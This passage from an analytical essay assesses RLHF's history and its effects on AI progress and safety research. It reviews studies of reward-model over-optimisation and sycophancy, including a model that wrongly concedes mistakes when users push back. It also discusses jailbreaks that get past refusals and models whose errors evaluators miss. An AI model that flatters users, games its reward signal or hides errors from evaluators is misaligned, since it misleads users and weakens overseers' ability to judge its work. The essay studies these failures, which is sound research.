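More than four years passed between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT's general release. One possible explanation is that the method was valuable all along but almost nobody outside OpenAI's circle pursued it, which would mean the safety researchers were hard to replace. Another is that the method needed better models. The failed prototype of mid-2017 supports the second explanation, as does Christiano's experience with the next steps after RLHF. He had expected debate and related ideas to start working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, and in the comments he admitted he was wrong by about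 two orders of magnitude in model size. He thought the most compelling argument against the value of his early work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied something that worked at smaller scale.

Both readings are probably partly right. The waiting explains why nobody sold an RLHF assistant in 2018. It doesn't explain why Google, which had its own large language models, trained its dialogue model LaMDA with supervised methods, or why RLHF's success surprised researchers at Meta. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper says that reinforcement learning had seemed a rather shadowy field to language researchers but had proved highly effective. Specialists at two rich laboratories evidently did not see RLHF as the obvious next step.

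Without RLHF, companies would most likely have used instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of instructions with good answers and uses no reinforcement learning. The FLAN and T0 projects had both done this by the time of the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI's supervised version did better than either. A company could also have bought more hand-written answers, asked people to rate the model's outputs, and trained on the best ones. The result would have been worse than InstructGPT but much better than plain GPT-3. The company would also have been halfway to RLHF, because collecting ratings would have given it most of what it needed to train a reward model.

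DPO is weaker evidence that others would have found a way without the earlier work. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and relied largely on comparison data from OpenAI and Anthropic.

If OpenAI and DeepMind had never had safety teams, a delay of one or two years in RLHF seems plausible. This is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to Schulman's team could reasonably say a few months. The delay to AI progress as a whole would have been far shorter, and seems more likely to have been weeks than days or years, because instruction tuning would have provided a good part of the usefulness and larger models would have kept arriving.

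This estimate doesn't cover a broader version of the objection. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the strongest argument for a harmful effect was that safety-minded people helped to train large language models at all, apart from RLHF. Amodei has since connected the two, saying that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If he remembers the motive correctly, the wish to do safety research helped to produce GPT-3, and citations of the 2017 paper wouldn't show this. There were also causes outside safety research. Christiano pointed out that Google's language researchers introduced the transformer and that Radford's work on pre-training it had no relationship to alignment.

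Christiano has said different things about whether bringing ChatGPT forward did harm. In the later footnote to his post, he wrote that speeding up a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week did no major harm and was plausibly good. Talking to Patel, he said slower AI development would be quite good and guessed, though he wasn't sure, that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance. He said getting AI to do what people want is part of a "basket" of things that make the technology work, so progress on it also contributes to harms such as making it easier for an authoritarian ruler to govern without people's cooperation. He still thought alignment work was worthwhile because he cared most about the risk of AI systems seizing control, and he expected the work to reduce that risk substantially before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

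He also estimated that if developers slowed down by a year, they would later make up half to two-thirds of the lost time by quickly picking up easy improvements. If the same holds in reverse, a four-week speed-up in 2022 would bring powerful AI forward by about two weeks or less.

### Did RLHF prepare the way for reasoning models?

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length about mathematics and programming problems before answering. If RLHF gave them the teams and tools for this, its effect on capabilities could be much larger than any effect Christiano and Habryka discussed in early 2023.

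This is conjecture, but the two kinds of training have much in common. In both, a language model writes many answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A company that already ran RLHF had software for generating and scoring text at scale and engineers who knew how such training goes wrong. Christiano recalled that even the 2019 project "required building significant infrastructure for scaling and working with language models".

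Reasoning training can do without the labellers and the reward model, the parts specific to RLHF, because a program can check the final answer instead. Researchers had trained agents to play games by scoring them with a fixed rule long before 2017. DeepMind and OpenAI had many specialists in that kind of reinforcement learning whose expertise did not come from work on human preferences. They might have turned to language models as soon as the models could solve some problems unaided, even without RLHF.

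Engineers' accounts of which RLHF code and staff they reused would be the best evidence of whether that work sped up reasoning models. Without them, one could compare how quickly companies with and without RLHF experience produced reasoning models once they had similar base models and computing power. If both groups took about as long, experience with RLHF cannot have mattered much.

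## Did wide adoption help safety research in return?

Wide adoption of RLHF gave safety researchers commercial assistants to test, large sets of human comparisons to analyse and many new colleagues. The clearest benefit was a better understanding of how RLHF fails. It is less clear that this made AI systems much safer, and some researchers worry that RLHF's success made alignment look closer to solved than it was.

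### Refusals, statisticians and real systems

The benefit most people have seen is that assistants refuse some harmful requests. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, while Anthropic's first assistant learned from comparisons to refuse politely. But users can often get round such refusals. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cited many reports on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, and concluded that RLHF had not made models robust to them. They thought RLHF seemed to improve average behaviour but had an unclear effect on the worst behaviour, which matters more for preventing rare disasters.

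Adoption also brought in other disciplines. Liu and colleagues, who work in biostatistics, in statistics and at a business school, wrote their 2026 review of RLHF partly to introduce statisticians to the subject. They describe a prompt as a covariate (an input variable) and fitting a simple reward model as logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes. They recommend that statisticians study how uncertain a reward model's scores are and how to treat labellers who disagree. Safety researchers need answers to both questions. However, a single review doesn't show how many statisticians have joined the field, and some who do will be working on product quality.

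The third benefit was that wide adoption gave safety researchers real systems to study. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used an imaginary cleaning robot as its main example of reward hacking. By 2023, researchers could run experiments on the reward models that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to train their assistants.

### How much optimisation can a reward model take?

OpenAI's summarisation team had already seen summaries improve and then get worse as it optimised harder against the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect much more precisely, using InstructGPT's prompts and training set-up. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* six years earlier.

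Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" needed, so it used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the paper used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

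They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed

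R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets how quickly the score improves at first and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2, which are made-up values. In best-of-n sampling, the gain then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 1.16, and at d = 5 the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and only then tested it up to 60,000, so its success there was a genuine prediction.

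Proxy reward models withstood more optimisation when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't.

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues got about the same gold score at any given distance with or without it, so the penalty did no more than stopping the training early would have. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. Collecting new comparisons looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. With β at 0.2 and d at 5, four rounds would add about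 1.4. This supports the 2017 team's practice of asking for comparisons throughout training, although the calculation rests on simplifying assumptions that they did not test.

Gao and colleagues blamed the fall in the gold score mainly on responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, which is also why a summariser trained without a penalty could end up writing strings of dates. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the true score. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the true score. Choosing by the proxy gives half the improvement that the proxy score suggests, but choosing more strictly still raises the true score.

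Because the gold model isn't a person, the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its labels but not how far the labels depart from what people want. The 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an example of the second kind of error. Gao and colleagues also thought their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution in applying their formulas to systems that might be powerful enough.

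Over-optimisation has not gone away with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the starting model. Their explanation is that training on preferences resembles picking the best of many random draws from a noisy ranking. More draws give a better best one, but by less and less each time. Once K is larger than about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

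Under the formula, extra safety margin requires many more comparisons. Going from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues report that their formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Like Gao's group, they used a model in place of people, so their ceiling doesn't allow for labellers' mistakes.

### Why assistants agree with their users

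Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

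To find out whether the training rewarded this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They prepared three replies to each prompt: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the persuasive reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one an earlier reward model scored highest.

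Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with bare corrections is somewhat unfair, since the sycophantic reply may deserve a higher score for being longer and better written. The 45% is more worrying because both replies gave reasons.

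Sharma and colleagues then asked crowd-workers to choose between the sycophantic replies and the explained corrections without using the internet. The workers usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so flattery can't explain their errors, which came from not always being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Asking more people like them would therefore not be enough to correct the reward model on hard questions.

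In a final test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Choosing replies this way reduced sycophancy, but about 75% of those chosen for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25% with an ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies.

### Is preference training to blame?

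Sharma and colleagues thought human preferences were one of several causes of sycophancy, and noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Later writers often left out this qualification. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says the evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is mostly observational, and that it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

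In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training to find the source of sycophancy. The three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it gives flattering personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after learning only to imitate written answers was already at least 92% as high as its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

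One of the largest increases came later still. On the opinion test, a model called OLMo 3 went from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. That stage did not use human preferences directly.

These results are good evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy, but RLHF as OpenAI and Anthropic practised it may still contribute. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers used DPO or a related method without a separate reward model. Some of the written answers that the models imitated may also have come from assistants that had themselves had preference training, which could have spread sycophancy through the data. Yang and colleagues found that these written answers made up much more of the training data than the preference comparisons did.

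The comparisons themselves favour agreement only modestly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. In Anthropic's public comparisons, which Sharma and colleagues had also analysed, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. This gap of 10.6 percentage points was the largest in the three datasets they examined, and the gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

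For mistaken claims about morals and personal relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The choice of people and questions evidently makes a large difference. This is a problem for *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy because comparisons can't separate better answers from more agreeable ones. The argument is stronger for the hard misconceptions, where the judges can't tell which answer is better.

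Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect outside training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. Companies that have improved their preference data can therefore bring some sycophancy back by personalising their products. Replacing human judges with AI ones doesn't remove the problem either. When the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge, instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that de-emphasised them.

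### Which flaws can better engineering fix?

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems with RLHF by the part of the method they affect. They also separated "tractable" problems, which better versions of RLHF could reasonably address, from "fundamental" ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome. They listed 13 of the first and 10 of the second:

| Part of the method | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a tractable problem | Example of a fundamental problem |
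|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Labellers make mistakes when they are short of time | A confident wrong answer can mislead people |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Developers can usually test it only indirectly and at high cost | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | Training makes the model's answers less varied | The policy may pursue the wrong goal in new situations, even after correct rewards |
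| Training both together | 2 | 0 | The policy moves towards responses on which the reward model is inaccurate | None listed |

The reward model has the highest share of fundamental problems. Averaging people's judgements into a single score treats disagreement as noise, so the score favours the majority's view. In the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, labellers agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement came from carelessness, but some must have come from real differences in what people wanted, and a reward model can't separate the two.

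Comparisons also don't show how much better one option is. Casper and colleagues imagine a type of action that evaluators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its benefit. The first type wins most comparisons, although the second has an average value of 4. A system trained on these comparisons would learn to prefer the worse option.

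Sycophancy falls into both of their categories. They classed labellers' harmful biases, which a model may learn to flatter, as a tractable problem, and a system's ability to mislead its labellers as a fundamental one. The experiments above fit this fairly well. Choosing different annotators seems to reduce the preference for agreement, but Sharma's crowd-workers struggled with hard misconceptions even though they were only judging text from a 2023 model.

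Over-optimisation counts as fundamental, but developers can still manage it with larger reward models, more comparisons and earlier stopping. Casper and colleagues called the distinction soft, and it also depends on what people still call RLHF. For instance, they discussed giving labellers AI assistance, but noted that someone would then have to make sure the assisting AI was aligned.

### Did success create false reassurance?

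Casper and colleagues also worried about how people would interpret RLHF's success, and warned that relying on it without other safety techniques "risks doubling-down on flawed approaches to AI alignment". RLHF optimises for human approval, so its failures tend to be ones people find hard to notice. Developers usually judge the finished model by human approval too. If labellers can't see an error during training, they will probably miss it in the evaluation, and the model will look safer than it is.

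There is some direct evidence that people miss such errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. An assistant that makes fewer obvious mistakes after RLHF could therefore still make many hidden ones. This supports the first half of the worry, that the method can hide its own failures. The second half concerns what developers and the public came to believe, which Casper and colleagues presented as a risk but did not measure.

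Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that researchers needed a basic method before they could work productively on harder problems, an argument Casper and colleagues quote. Casper and colleagues distinguish between using RLHF to study alignment and using it to align products that people already use. Christiano was defending the first use, and their warning is mainly about the second. The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem, since a company can learn a lot from RLHF's failures in the laboratory and still trust it too much in a product.

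Some of the research on RLHF's flaws was about how to supervise systems that people can't evaluate, a problem that some worry RLHF drew effort away from. Sharma and colleagues didn't let their crowd-workers use the internet, to see how well non-experts could supervise a persuasive model. They concluded that developers needed more than unaided, non-expert ratings, and cited debate as one alternative. They could run this experiment because companies had built assistants with RLHF.

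Still, showing that unaided judgement fails is only a first step towards replacing it. Most research on debate and amplification had stayed theoretical for years while papers on preference training multiplied. Newcomers to preference training had not necessarily given up harder problems, since many would otherwise have done language-model work unrelated to safety. Researchers who moved from supervision to improving chatbots would be better evidence that preference training diverted effort from those problems. They could be found by checking what researchers who wrote early debate and amplification papers published later.

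### Did the critics get as much attention as the improvers?

Comparing citations of the critical papers with those of *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) would give a rough measure of how much attention returned to safety. Gao's paper appeared in October 2022, DPO in May 2023, and the papers by Casper, Sharma and their colleagues later in 2023. These dates are close enough that totals from one database on a single day would be fairly comparable. DPO is a demanding comparison because it is among the most-cited papers of its year.

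The critical results did reach mainstream researchers. Aouad and colleagues call Gao's paper seminal, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers its finding under reward hacking. The book advises students not to rely on a high reward-model score alone, but to also check a system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Students with no prior interest in AI safety can now learn about this failure along with the method.

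Citations of the critical papers would still overstate the attention paid to safety. Over-optimisation wastes training and produces bad answers, and users complain about flattery, so companies have commercial reasons to study both. They have less reason to study errors that neither customers nor labellers can detect, though these errors matter most for supervising very capable systems. A useful count would separate papers that cite Gao or Sharma to improve answers people can judge from those that cite them to study answers people can't.
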